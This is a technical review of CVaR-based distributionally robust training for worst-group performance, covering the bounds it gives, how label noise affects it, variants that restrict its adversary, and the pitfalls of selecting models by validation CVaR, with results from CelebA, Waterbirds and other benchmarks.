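The bound implies that $\alpha$ should equal the smallest group's share, but in most of these experiments a much larger value worked best. The table compares the best $\alpha$ with the worst group's share for the four datasets of Liu and colleagues. The last column gives the largest possible average training loss for that group, as a multiple of CVaR.

| | Best α | Worst group's share of training data | Its largest possible share of the tail set | Limit on its risk |
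|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.2 | 1.2% | 6% | 17 × CVaR |
| CelebA | 0.00852 | 0.85% | 100% | 1 × CVaR |
| MultiNLI | 0.5 | 1.0% | 2% | 50 × CVaR |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 0.5 | 0.9% | 2% | 55 × CVaR |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, no example's weight can more than double, so CVaR DRO and ERM unsurprisingly performed almost the same on MultiNLI. With such settings, CVaR DRO mildly reweights training towards hard examples but does not minimise a useful bound on worst-group risk, so only its results can justify using it.

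CelebA is the puzzling case because the two papers disagree on the best $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues did best with 0.00852, the smallest value they tried. Zhai and colleagues did best with values between 0.1 and 0.25 across their CVaR, chi-square and DORO runs, all far above the smallest group's share.

Zhai and colleagues also defined the groups differently. They crossed hair colour with eight features, including age, hair texture and whether the annotators had found the person attractive, which gives 16 overlapping groups instead of the four groups of hair colour and gender. The worst group may differ between the two definitions, but blond men are the rarest group in both, so the same value of $\alpha$ guarantees a bound. The papers differ in other ways that could matter as much, such as the network (ResNet-50 or ResNet-18), the strength of regularisation and the batch size (128 or 400).

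A larger $\alpha$ should work better in practice because it gives each batch more examples to average over and dilutes label noise. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise, since $\varepsilon = 0.005$ worked best for DORO. That would be some 800 images, enough to fill more than half of a tail set of 1,387 but only 5% of the tail set at $\alpha = 0.1$. But a larger $\alpha$ weakens the guarantee, since the limit on blond men's average loss is about 12 times CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 29 times at $\alpha = 0.25$.

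### Where CVaR training stands in 2026

Recent comparisons still use CVaR as a baseline, and it often improves on ERM. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on fixed text features from CivilComments-WILDS, so that only the training objective varied. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
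|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| LV-Group (their method) | 82.8% | 51.6% |

CVaR gains about 21 points here, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned BERT model of Liu and colleagues. A linear classifier can't fit every example, so the weights CVaR puts on examples have more influence on what it learns, and ERM also leaves far more room for improvement. Even so, CVaR reached only half the worst-group accuracy of group DRO. LV-Group, which also uses group labels, filters out unusual inputs and then adds a small weight on the highest remaining loss to the group DRO objective. Group DRO on the same filtered data scored 45.3%, so filtering alone did not produce LV-Group's gain.

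The most favourable recent results for CVaR come from fine-tuning a pretrained model. *PERO* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a transformer to classify encrypted network traffic. Its CVaR baseline runs the full model on a large pool of candidate examples and trains on those with the highest losses. This baseline beat ERM on all three datasets, for example by 98.1% to 97.0% on USTC-TFC.

They also report accuracy on the tenth of examples with the highest losses, which was 80.8% with CVaR and 69.9% with ERM. This gap restates the overall result on a larger scale. Nearly all the errors are in that tenth, so an overall error rate of 3.0% becomes a tail error rate of 30%, as the formula $e/\alpha$ predicts. Their class-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each type of traffic, is more informative. On the same tenth, it rose from 31% with ERM to 76% with CVaR, so CVaR's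 remaining errors were less damaging to particular classes. None of these scores is a worst-group accuracy.

The improvement required much more time and memory. On another of the datasets, CVaR took 1.57 seconds per step against 0.86 for ERM, and 26 gigabytes of memory against 12. PERO reduces both to about ERM's level by training a small network to predict which examples will have high losses. The predictions have a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with the real losses, yet PERO matched or beat exact CVaR on accuracy. One possible reason is that the small network receives the input but not the label, so it can't single out an ordinary example because its label is wrong.

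*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applies trimming outside classification, to predicting how long patients will survive. In the standard Cox model, one patient's loss depends on the other patients still at risk, so an algorithm can't just sort the losses and drop the largest. The paper's method instead alternates between adjusting two sets of weights, one that plays down likely outliers and one that emphasises the tail of the remaining losses. For losses that don't depend on other examples, the method includes CVaR-DORO as a special case.

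They corrupted some of the survival times in the training data and chose settings by the tail loss on validation data, without using group labels. The table shows their results for a small neural network on METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset. The C-index is the proportion of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, so random ranking gives about 0.5.

| | Tail loss on test data | Worst-group C-index |
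|---|---|---|
| Standard Cox network | 6.56 | 0.508 |
| Outlier-robust Cox | 6.30 | 0.545 |
| Chi-square DRO | 5.84 | 0.533 |
| Trimming and tail reweighting | 5.90 | 0.585 |

Chi-square DRO has the lowest tail loss but not the best worst-group score. The standard deviations over ten runs are between 0.04 and 0.09, so only the larger differences are meaningful. The mismatch may also be partly because the C-index measures ranking and the loss does not. On the second dataset, the worst-group scores of the leading methods were too close to distinguish. The benefit of trimming is clearer in a simulation with 2% outliers. Without trimming, the method's accuracy fluctuated widely during training, but with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it settled at a worst-group C-index of about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the standard model.

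### Signs that the tail set is not the worst group

Someone training with CVaR can look for signs of several of these failures. The first two checks need group labels on at least a sample of the training data.

- **Few members of the group are in the tail set.** This can happen even when the tail set is as large as the group, as it was on CelebA.
- **The group's share of the tail set falls during training**, as it did on MultiNLI.
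- **$\alpha$ is many times the group's share.** Most of the tail set then has to come from elsewhere, whatever the model does.
- **The tail set changes a great deal from one epoch to the next.** A tail set that tracked one group would have a fairly stable membership.
- **CVaR falls steadily while validation accuracy jumps around.** This was the pattern on COMPAS before the removal of the high-loss examples.
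- **Trimming a fraction of a per cent of the losses transforms the result.** A few extreme examples were then driving the training.
- **CVaR stalls near $\log 2$ in a two-class problem.** Mislabelled or unpredictable examples may have filled the tail set.
- **Many of the highest-loss examples turn out to be mislabelled or ambiguous when someone looks at them.** Checking a hundred by hand is cheap and needs no group labels.

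## Limiting the tail to plausible groups

Ruling out sets of examples that match no real group brings CVaR closer to worst-group risk, but requires an assumption about what the groups look like. The strongest assumption is that a complete list of the groups is available. Weaker assumptions are that group membership depends only on the input, or that a simple rule can describe it.

### Averaging the loss before taking the tail

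As in Li and colleagues' method, averaging the loss over similar examples before taking the tail rules out many implausible sets. Write $X$ for the input and $G$ for the group. If the groups partition the population and the input determines the group, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid G]\big) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X]\big) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell).$$

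The middle term uses the expected loss for each input, averaged over the labels that could come with it.

To prove the second inequality, let the adversary choose a factor $w(X)$ that is at most $1/\alpha$, averages 1 and is the same for all examples with the same input. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(X)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X]\big] = \mathbb{E}[w(X)\,\ell].$$

The right side is the expected loss under one of the reweightings that per-example CVaR allows, so it can't exceed $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)$. The same argument proves the first inequality, because a factor that depends only on the group is also a function of the input.

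When $\alpha$ is no larger than the worst group's share, the first term equals $R_{\max}$, because the worst group's members are enough to fill the tail and each is assigned the group's average loss. When $\alpha$ is larger, the tail also includes groups with lower average loss, and the term can fall below $R_{\max}$.

Suppose the ten losses from before are errors in predicting the drug dose that ten patients need. The patients form five pairs, the two patients in each pair have identical medical records, and the first two pairs belong to group A.

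| Record | Group | Losses | Average for the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.4, 0.2 | 1.30 |
| 2 | A | 1.6, 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | B | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | B | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 5 | B | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25 |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR is 2.0 over patients, 1.3 over records and 1.15 over groups. The CVaR over groups is group A's average loss, which is the worst-group risk. The CVaR over patients is 0.85 higher, of which 0.7 comes from differences between patients with the same record and 0.15 from differences between records within group A.

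The gap is therefore due to the spread of losses within groups, and Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, bounded it. Kallus wanted to know how a policy affects the worst-affected tenth of people when nobody can observe its effect on any one person. Restated for losses, the result is

$$0 \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X]\big) \le \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sd}(\ell \mid X)\big],$$

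where sd is the standard deviation. For the patients, the average standard deviation within a record is 0.46, so the limit is 1.15, against an actual gap of 0.7. The same bound holds with $G$ in place of $X$. For small groups it is weak: at the Waterbirds value of $\alpha = 0.011$, an average standard deviation of 0.1 within groups allows a gap of about 4.5.

### Known groups

When the groups are known, group DRO is the obvious choice. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times that group's current loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Weight therefore builds up on groups whose loss stays high.

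CVaR over group averages is an alternative when there are many groups and some are tiny. It pools the worst groups until they make up a share $\alpha$ of the data, so a group with three members can't dominate training.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) used this approach to train language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, which is lower for better models. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews, while one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43.

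CVaR over individual sentences is a poor remedy because the sentences with the highest losses are often the strangest. In a toy example, a small enough $\alpha$ makes the model give an ungrammatical sentence the same probability as valid ones. Oren and colleagues instead grouped sentences into topics with latent Dirichlet allocation and took CVaR over the topics' average losses. Compared with ordinary training on the same mixture, this lowered perplexity by 5.5 points on reviews and by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

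These gains also depended on changing the loss. Some topics are harder to predict than others however good the model is, and with the usual loss, training concentrated almost entirely on long news stories. Oren and colleagues therefore subtracted each topic's lowest achievable loss, which they estimated with a simple model of word pairs. The objective is then the worst *excess* loss of any large enough mixture of topics, which differs from $R_{\max}$. Group DRO has the same difficulty when one group's labels are unavoidably noisy.

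With only a few groups, CVaR over groups is usually the maximum. Mansouri (2026) points this out in *Fisher-Glass Learning* for an audit that gave the four Waterbirds groups equal weight and used a 5% tail. The audit measured information about the task instead of loss, but the arithmetic is the same.

A group average from a small sample is also uncertain. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) bounds the difference between CVaR over groups on the training data and on new data. If the groups are weighted by their shares of $m$ training examples, the square of the error term in one of its bounds is a sum over groups, divided by $2\alpha m$. When $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share, $\alpha m$ is the number of examples in that group. If that group is the 56 waterbirds on land, the error term at 95% confidence is about 0.54 for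 a loss between 0 and 1, even if the part that depends on the model's complexity is zero.

On four datasets with rare classes, Atbir and colleagues got better F-scores when they treated each class as a group than when they treated each example as its own group. The bound did not help them choose $\alpha$, because it is always tightest at $\alpha = 1$, where CVaR is the ordinary weighted average.

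Neither group DRO nor CVaR over groups gives a guarantee for a group missing from the list, whether the list comes from human labels or estimated topics.

### Groups that depend only on the input

Duchi and colleagues do without group labels by making an assumption about how groups differ. Groups can contain different inputs, but for any given input, the labels must have the same distribution in every group. They then minimise the middle term of the ordering,

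$$\min_t\ \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X] - t)_+\big] \Big\},$$

which is an upper bound on the average loss of every such group with a share of at least $\alpha$.

One of their examples shows how much tighter this can be. The model is a line through the origin, and the loss is the absolute error. For 15% of the points, $X$ is between −1 and 0 and $Y$ is exactly $-X$. For the rest, $X$ is between 0 and 1 and $Y$ is $X$ plus standard normal noise. The line $Y = X$ fits the larger group, and its average loss is 1.0 on the smaller group and 0.8 on the larger one. At $\alpha = 0.15$, the CVaR of the expected loss given $X$ is 1.16, but per-example CVaR is 1.89. About three quarters of the per-example tail set consists of points from the larger group with large noise.

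Averaging over labels removes noise that no model could predict. In the earlier example of an unpredictable outcome that occurs for 90% of people, the input-based CVaR of predicting 0.9 is 0.33 instead of 2.3, and minimising it no longer pushes the prediction to 0.5. Randomly flipped labels average out in a similar way, so there is no need to trim the highest losses.

The expected loss for an input is hard to estimate when the input appears only once. If several annotators have labelled each example, the loss can be averaged over their labels. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues require the adversary's weights to change gradually with the input, so that similar examples get similar weights. A smoothness constant controls how fast the weights can change. When it is zero, the method reduces to ERM, and as it grows, the method approaches per-example DRO.

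In theory, the method needs an enormous amount of data. The recommended version's guaranteed error shrinks as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $n$ examples with $d$-dimensional inputs, so with ten dimensions, halving it takes about 2,000 times as many examples. In simulations with 50 dimensions, however, the method did better than both ERM and per-example DRO once there were more than about 1,000 examples.

On COMPAS, Duchi and colleagues compared the methods with $\alpha = 0.4$ on seven ways of splitting people into two groups, such as Black or not and female or not. For each split, they recorded the error rate of the group that did worse. Per-example CVaR raised this error by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points compared with ERM. With its best smoothness setting, the input-based method lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six splits and raised it by 0.4 on the seventh, which is within the margin of error. This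 is a small improvement over ERM and a larger one over per-example CVaR.

### Why this does not solve Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, the group depends on both the label and the background. Neither of the two ways to apply the input-based method works.

If $X$ is the whole photograph, it determines the type of bird and therefore the label and the loss. $\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X]$ is then the loss itself, so the method's exact objective is per-example CVaR again. The smoothness requirement can still rule out some sets of examples, but whether it keeps the right ones depends on which photographs count as similar.

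If $X$ is only the background, the method averages waterbirds on land with landbirds on land, and the errors on the few waterbirds have little effect on the average. The ordinary Waterbirds model has an average error of about 1% on land and 7% on water when its group errors are weighted by training shares. CVaR over backgrounds at $\alpha = 0.011$ is therefore about 7%, well below the worst-group error of 27.4%. It fails to bound the worst-group error from above because the label distribution for a given background differs completely between the groups.

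The same problem can be harder to notice in data about people. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. People of different races who committed the same crime may reoffend at different rates because of income or location, which the data does not record. If such unrecorded factors can change the expected loss for a given input by at most $\delta$, a group's risk can exceed the input-based CVaR by at most $\delta$. The method can allow for this, but the user must choose $\delta$, and a very large value reduces the method to per-example DRO.

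### Groups that a simple rule can describe

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* allows groups to depend on the label but assumes that they are simple. Among examples with the same label, a basic feature such as background or lighting should determine membership. Images labelled "waterbird" that show land backgrounds fit this assumption, unlike an arbitrary list of 56 unrelated photographs.

The method, BR-DRO, replaces the unrestricted adversary of CVaR with a weak one:

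$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\ \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}(\gamma)}\ \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(x, y)\,(\ell - t)\big] \Big\}.$$

Each $w$ gives every example a weight between 0 and 1. If $\mathcal{W}$ contained all such functions, the maximizing one would give weight 1 to losses above $t$ and 0 to the rest, and the objective would be ordinary CVaR. The constant $\gamma$ restricts the class to functions with a short description, relative to a prior chosen before seeing the data. The maximum over this smaller class is at most CVaR.

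The restricted value is still an upper bound on the risk of any group that the adversary can express. Suppose a group has share $p \ge \alpha$ and the class contains the function that is $\alpha/p$ on the group and zero elsewhere. With this function, the objective equals the group's average loss for every $t$, so the maximum is at least that loss.

In practice, the adversary is a small network or a single linear layer. It receives the features from the classifier's last layer, together with the label, and returns a weight. Training alternates between the two:

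1. The classifier takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.
2. The adversary takes a step that raises the weights of examples with losses above $t$ and lowers the others, with a penalty on its own complexity.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments-WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
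| JTT | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| BR-DRO (small network) | 86.3 | 80.9 | 68.7 |
| Group DRO | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

BR-DRO closed between two thirds and nine tenths of the gap between CVaR DRO and group DRO. The paper's summary says that BR-DRO matches group DRO, but this is only roughly true on CivilComments-WILDS. BR-DRO did about as well as JTT, which is simpler. It also needs some group labels in the validation data for tuning, although on some datasets a balanced validation set was enough for decent results.

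A further test supports the explanation that the improvement comes from restricting the adversary. The paper measured the share of minority-group examples among the 10% of training examples with the highest weights. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, this share was consistently higher for BR-DRO than for CVaR DRO. As the complexity penalty was relaxed, BR-DRO's results moved towards those of CVaR DRO.

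### Label noise and the excess-risk bounds

JTT and BR-DRO differ more when some training labels are wrong. When *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* added random label noise to the Waterbirds and CelebA training sets, BR-DRO had clearly higher worst-group accuracy than JTT and CVaR DRO. On a synthetic dataset with noisy labels, JTT gave extra weight mainly to the mislabelled points, and the classifier memorised them. An adversary that could use only a few features gave extra weight to the true minority instead.

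The adversary receives the label as well as the features, which weakens the argument that no simple rule can pick out randomly mislabelled examples. Once the features separate the two types of bird, "looks like a landbird but has the label waterbird" is a simple rule that picks out mislabelled landbirds. The paper acknowledges that its method would then concentrate on the noise. The experiments suggest that this did not happen much at the noise levels tested, but the assumption doesn't rule it out.

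The paper also bounds what it calls excess risk. This is the largest difference, over all permitted reweightings, between the risk of the trained model and the risk of the best model for that reweighting. In one setting, where the weight functions are smooth and their size is at most $B$, the excess risk is of order $B$. A small $B$ gives a small excess risk, but mostly because the adversary can then hardly change the weights, which also removes the protection.

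In the other setting, the class of weight functions has a complexity (VC dimension) of order $\gamma$ and the loss is at most $M$. The excess risk is then of order

$$\frac{M}{\alpha}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n^{\gamma}}\Big).$$

With 4,795 training images and $\gamma = 1$, the bracketed term is 0.9998, so the bound is almost the same as with no restriction. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than this theorem.

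### When the adversary cannot express the group

If a group is not simple in the required sense, BR-DRO can miss it completely. Suppose 10% of examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have zero loss, but nothing in the features distinguishes the two sets. The adversary must then give every example the same weight, so the objective equals the average loss of 0.1, while the group's risk and the per-example CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ are both 1.

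This could happen to speakers of an accent if the classifier's features don't represent the accent. If the simplest available rule instead selects the group along with an equal number of zero-loss examples, the objective may reflect only half of the group's risk. A low BR-DRO value therefore suggests low risk only for groups that the adversary could have selected.

For the restriction to help, simple groups also have to be the actual source of the problem. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from new hospitals, BR-DRO with a linear adversary reached 71.2% average accuracy, against 70.6% for ERM, a difference well within the error margins. On FMoW, where the task is to classify land use in satellite images, its accuracy in the worst region was 32.3%, against 32.4% for ERM. CVaR DRO was lower on both, at 66.8% and 31.0%, so the restriction avoided that loss of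 accuracy but produced no gain over ERM.

### Shifts inside a known group

Two papers from 2025 address the opposite problem, that even a complete list of groups may be too narrow because the few training examples from a small group may not represent it well. Both let the adversary change the group proportions and also shift the distribution inside each group. The resulting objective is at least $R_{\max}$ on the training distribution.

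The shift inside a group differs from the reweighting in CVaR, which can only make existing examples more or less common. If none of the blond men in the training photographs wears glasses, no set of weights can represent a future population in which they all do. Both papers therefore use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another.

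In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) move each training example in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty for the distance moved. They then update the group weights as in group DRO and train on the moved examples.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) instead moves the features in the network's last hidden layer and keeps the label fixed. An example can move at most $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in its group. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land can therefore move about eight times as far as a landbird on land.

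To test the method, they changed which members of the rarest group appeared in training. In the shifted CelebA, none of the blond men wore glasses in the training set and all of them wore glasses in the test set. In the shifted Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in the training set and seabirds in the test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, using oracle selection.

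| | Group DRO | Jo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8 | 72.1 |
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7 | 93.7 |

The Waterbirds scores are oddly higher with the shift than without it, because the dataset mislabels three species of landbird as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, worst-group accuracy on the original split rose by about four points, to 94.1% for group DRO and 95.1% for their method.

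On the original datasets, the extra robustness makes little difference. Its benefit is clearest on the shifted CelebA, but even there worst-group accuracy is 18 points lower than on the original test set. The method covers only shifts that correspond to small changes in the network's features, and it still needs a group label for every training example.

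## Selecting a model by its validation CVaR

Someone with no group labels still has to decide which checkpoint to keep. Average accuracy hardly reflects small groups, so validation CVaR looks like a sensible replacement. The procedure would be:

1. Fix one tail fraction $\alpha$ for scoring, and one loss, usually cross-entropy.
2. Compute each checkpoint's loss on every validation example.
3. Average the highest share $\alpha$ of those losses.
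4. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest average.

A network can push its training CVaR to zero by memorising the training examples, and computing CVaR on held-out data avoids this problem. But the model with the lower validation CVaR can still be worse for the worst group, as with models P and Q. The ranking also depends on the two choices in step 1.

### One α for every candidate

A search over CVaR DRO settings usually includes several values of $\alpha$, and training code often logs each run's objective at that run's own value. These numbers are not comparable, because the same model's CVaR rises as $\alpha$ shrinks. Model P, for example, has a CVaR of 1.0 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.36 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Picking the lowest logged value therefore favours runs with a large $\alpha$, regardless of model quality. All candidates must be scored at the same $\alpha$, even if they were trained at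 different values.

Even when all models are compared at the same $\alpha$, the choice of $\alpha$ is somewhat arbitrary and can change which model is selected. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.5 on every example, and another has a loss of 2 on a tenth of the examples and 0.1 on the rest. The second model has the lower CVaR only when $\alpha$ is above 0.475.

The bound is a reason to set the scoring $\alpha$ to the smallest group's share of the validation data, but the tail may then contain very few examples. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images. If it had the training set's proportions, a tail at $\alpha = 0.011$ would contain about 13 of them, and one mislabelled image whose loss rose from 1 to 9 would raise CVaR by 0.6. Lokhande and colleagues argue that CVaR training has a related problem, because the tail has to be close in size to an unknown smallest group and the user must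 therefore search over more values of $\alpha$. If an extensive search isn't possible, for example because the validation set is small, the selection can be unstable or wrong.

### The loss function and the model's confidence

With zero-one loss, choosing the model with the lowest CVaR is the same as choosing the one with the highest average accuracy, apart from ties. Selecting by CVaR therefore differs from selecting by accuracy only with a surrogate loss, which also depends on how confident the predictions are.

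Two models for a two-class problem each have the same error rate in every group. The squared error in the table is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

| | High-confidence model | Low-confidence model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in every group | 5% | 10% |
| Probability given to the predicted class | 95% | 60% |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| CVaR of cross-entropy at 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
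| CVaR of squared error at 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The high-confidence model makes half as many errors in every group, and its stated probability of 95% is exactly right. CVaR of cross-entropy still ranks it second, because each of its errors has a loss of 3.0 and these errors make up a quarter of the tail. Squared error can't exceed 1, so confident errors raise the CVaR less, and the high-confidence model ranks first.

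Rescaling the models' outputs gives a fairer comparison. Multiplying a network's outputs by a positive constant before converting them to probabilities changes its confidence but none of its predictions. If we choose each model's constant to minimize its CVaR of cross-entropy, the CVaR becomes 0.56 for the high-confidence model and 0.69 for the other, which ranks them correctly.

A network's outputs often keep growing after it has fitted its training data, which makes its predictions more confident. This raises the loss on misclassified validation examples even when no predicted label changes. Those examples make up much more of the tail than of the whole dataset, so selecting by CVaR can favour early or heavily regularised checkpoints for reasons unrelated to groups.

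### A direct test on CelebA

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on CelebA, using their 16 overlapping groups. They trained networks with five methods and saved a checkpoint after each of the 30 epochs. The robust methods all used $\alpha = 0.2$, and the two DORO methods discarded 0.5% of each batch. Four rules then chose between the checkpoints:

- oracle selection, by worst-group validation accuracy;
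- highest average validation accuracy;
- lowest validation CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$;
- lowest validation CVaR-DORO, with the same $\alpha$, after discarding the highest 0.5% of losses.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training method | Oracle | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 45.8 ± 1.9 | 44.8 ± 2.7 | 44.5 ± 2.7 |
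| CVaR | 49.9 ± 3.4 | 39.3 ± 3.6 | 38.7 ± 2.1 | 38.8 ± 2.1 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 45.4 ± 3.2 | 39.8 ± 2.4 | 41.3 ± 3.3 |
| Chi-square DRO | 63.4 ± 2.5 | 20.7 ± 3.9 | 21.4 ± 11.1 | 25.5 ± 9.1 |
| Chi-square DORO | 65.4 ± 1.0 | 22.1 ± 5.8 | 29.8 ± 12.1 | 23.6 ± 7.5 |

The same checkpoints had these average test accuracies:

| Training method | Oracle | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO |
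|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| CVaR | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| CVaR-DORO | 92.9 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Chi-square DRO | 82.4 | 90.7 | 87.3 | 89.2 |
| Chi-square DORO | 80.7 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 88.8 |

All three label-free rules did much worse than the oracle, and the oracle's interval did not overlap theirs in any row. For CVaR-DORO, choosing the epoch by lowest CVaR instead of by the oracle gave a result 32 points worse with the same training settings.

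The evidence that CVaR is worse than average accuracy as a selection rule is much weaker. Selecting by average accuracy scored higher for ERM, CVaR and CVaR-DORO, while selecting by lowest CVaR scored higher for the two chi-square methods, by 0.8 and 7.8 points. The intervals for the label-free rules overlap in every row. The overlap is smallest for CVaR-DORO, where the interval for lowest CVaR ends at 42.20 and the one for average accuracy starts at 42.17. If the rules chose from the same training runs, a paired comparison might show a difference between them, but the paper reports only the individual intervals.

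Selection also changed which training method looked best. With the oracle, CVaR-DORO led ERM by 18 points. Under each label-free rule, ERM had the highest worst-group accuracy of the five methods, though it led CVaR-DORO by only 0.4 points when models were selected by average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues conclude that DRO and DORO need a better selection rule, not that they are inferior to ERM. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues similarly found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA fell sharply when they tuned CVaR DRO and other label-free methods by average accuracy.

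### Why the lowest CVaR chose poor checkpoints

Zhai and colleagues explain the failure by the ordering problem, which affects CVaR-DORO as well as CVaR.

That explanation is correct but incomplete, because CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ wasn't an upper bound on the average loss of the groups that mattered. Judging by the training counts, only six of the 16 groups each make up at least 20% of the images, and none of the six is blond. Blond people make up 15% of the images and blond men 0.85%, so the scoring rule guaranteed only that the average loss for blond men was at most about 23 times CVaR.

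The size of the tail also explains why the CVaR rules chose such accurate checkpoints. A model with 95.7% accuracy misclassifies 4.3% of the images. In a two-class problem, every misclassified example has a higher cross-entropy loss than every correctly classified one, so a 20% tail contains all the errors, and correctly classified images fill the remaining 15.7 percentage points. The score then depends on the number of errors and how confident the model was in them, but not on whether they are concentrated among blond men.

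A smaller scoring $\alpha$ might have done better, but Zhai and colleagues report results only for 0.2. At 0.0085, the tail would contain about 170 of the 19,867 validation images. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, as Zhai and colleagues guess for CelebA, about 100 validation images would be mislabelled, and these could fill much of that tail. Another problem is that the rule ranks models by cross-entropy, while the table reports accuracy.

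### Is any rule provably better than average accuracy?

Zhai and colleagues go further and argue that no label-free rule can be provably better than choosing the model with the highest average accuracy. They argue that for any rule, there are groups for which the model it selects is no better than the most accurate one. They derive this from the theorem of Hu and colleagues that robust risk with zero-one loss never ranks a less accurate classifier first. Hu and colleagues had similarly concluded that tuning a regularisation penalty by that robust risk just finds the setting with the fewest errors.

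The groups can be constructed directly. Let $A$ be the most accurate model, with error rate $e_A$, and let $S$ be the model another rule selects, with error rate $e_S \ge e_A$. Every group must have a share of at least $\alpha$, where $\alpha \le 1/2$. Now make a group of share $\alpha$ out of $S$'s errors:

- If $e_S \ge \alpha$, fill the group entirely with examples that $S$ gets wrong. $S$ has an error rate of 100% there, and $A$ can't do worse.
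- If $e_S < \alpha$, put all of $S$'s errors in the group and fill it up with examples that $S$ gets right. The error rate of $S$ is $e_S/\alpha$. $A$'s error rate is at most $e_A/\alpha$, which is no higher.

Everyone else forms a second group, where $A$'s error rate is at most $e_A/(1-\alpha)$. This can't exceed $S$'s error rate in the first group, so $A$'s worst-group error is no higher than $S$'s.

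The even and uneven models from the discussion of classification error show that this implies little about a particular set of groups. On the original groups, the even model has a worst-group error of 5% and the uneven model 49%, although the uneven model makes slightly fewer errors overall. To reverse the worst-group ranking at $\alpha = 0.1$, we have to replace those groups with a new one, half of which consists of the even model's errors. The even model then has an error rate of 50% in that group, and the uneven model at most 49%.

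The claim is therefore true, but it concerns groups chosen after the model, with knowledge of its mistakes. Zhai and colleagues allow such groups because they define a group as any subset of inputs and labels. In their experiment, however, the groups combine hair colour with recorded features such as age and gender, and they were the same for every checkpoint.

Under zero-one loss, if a model's average error rate is $e$, the highest error rate that any group of share $\alpha$ could have is $\min(1, e/\alpha)$. The most accurate model therefore has the best guarantee across all possible groupings, and is the one to choose when the aim is to protect every group of that share. It can still do worse than a less accurate model on a particular grouping, as with the original groups of the even and uneven models.

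Restricting the groups removes the obstacle, because Hu and colleagues' proof needs an adversary that can weight each example separately. They note that the theorem fails when examples in the same category must share a weight. Zhai and colleagues likewise conclude that a provably better rule requires prior knowledge or reasonable assumptions about the groups.

### What later experiments found

A short literature search found no replication of the CelebA test with CVaR as the selection rule. Zhai and colleagues cite two other rules from 2021, Minmax and Greedy-Minmax, which also fell well short of the oracle.

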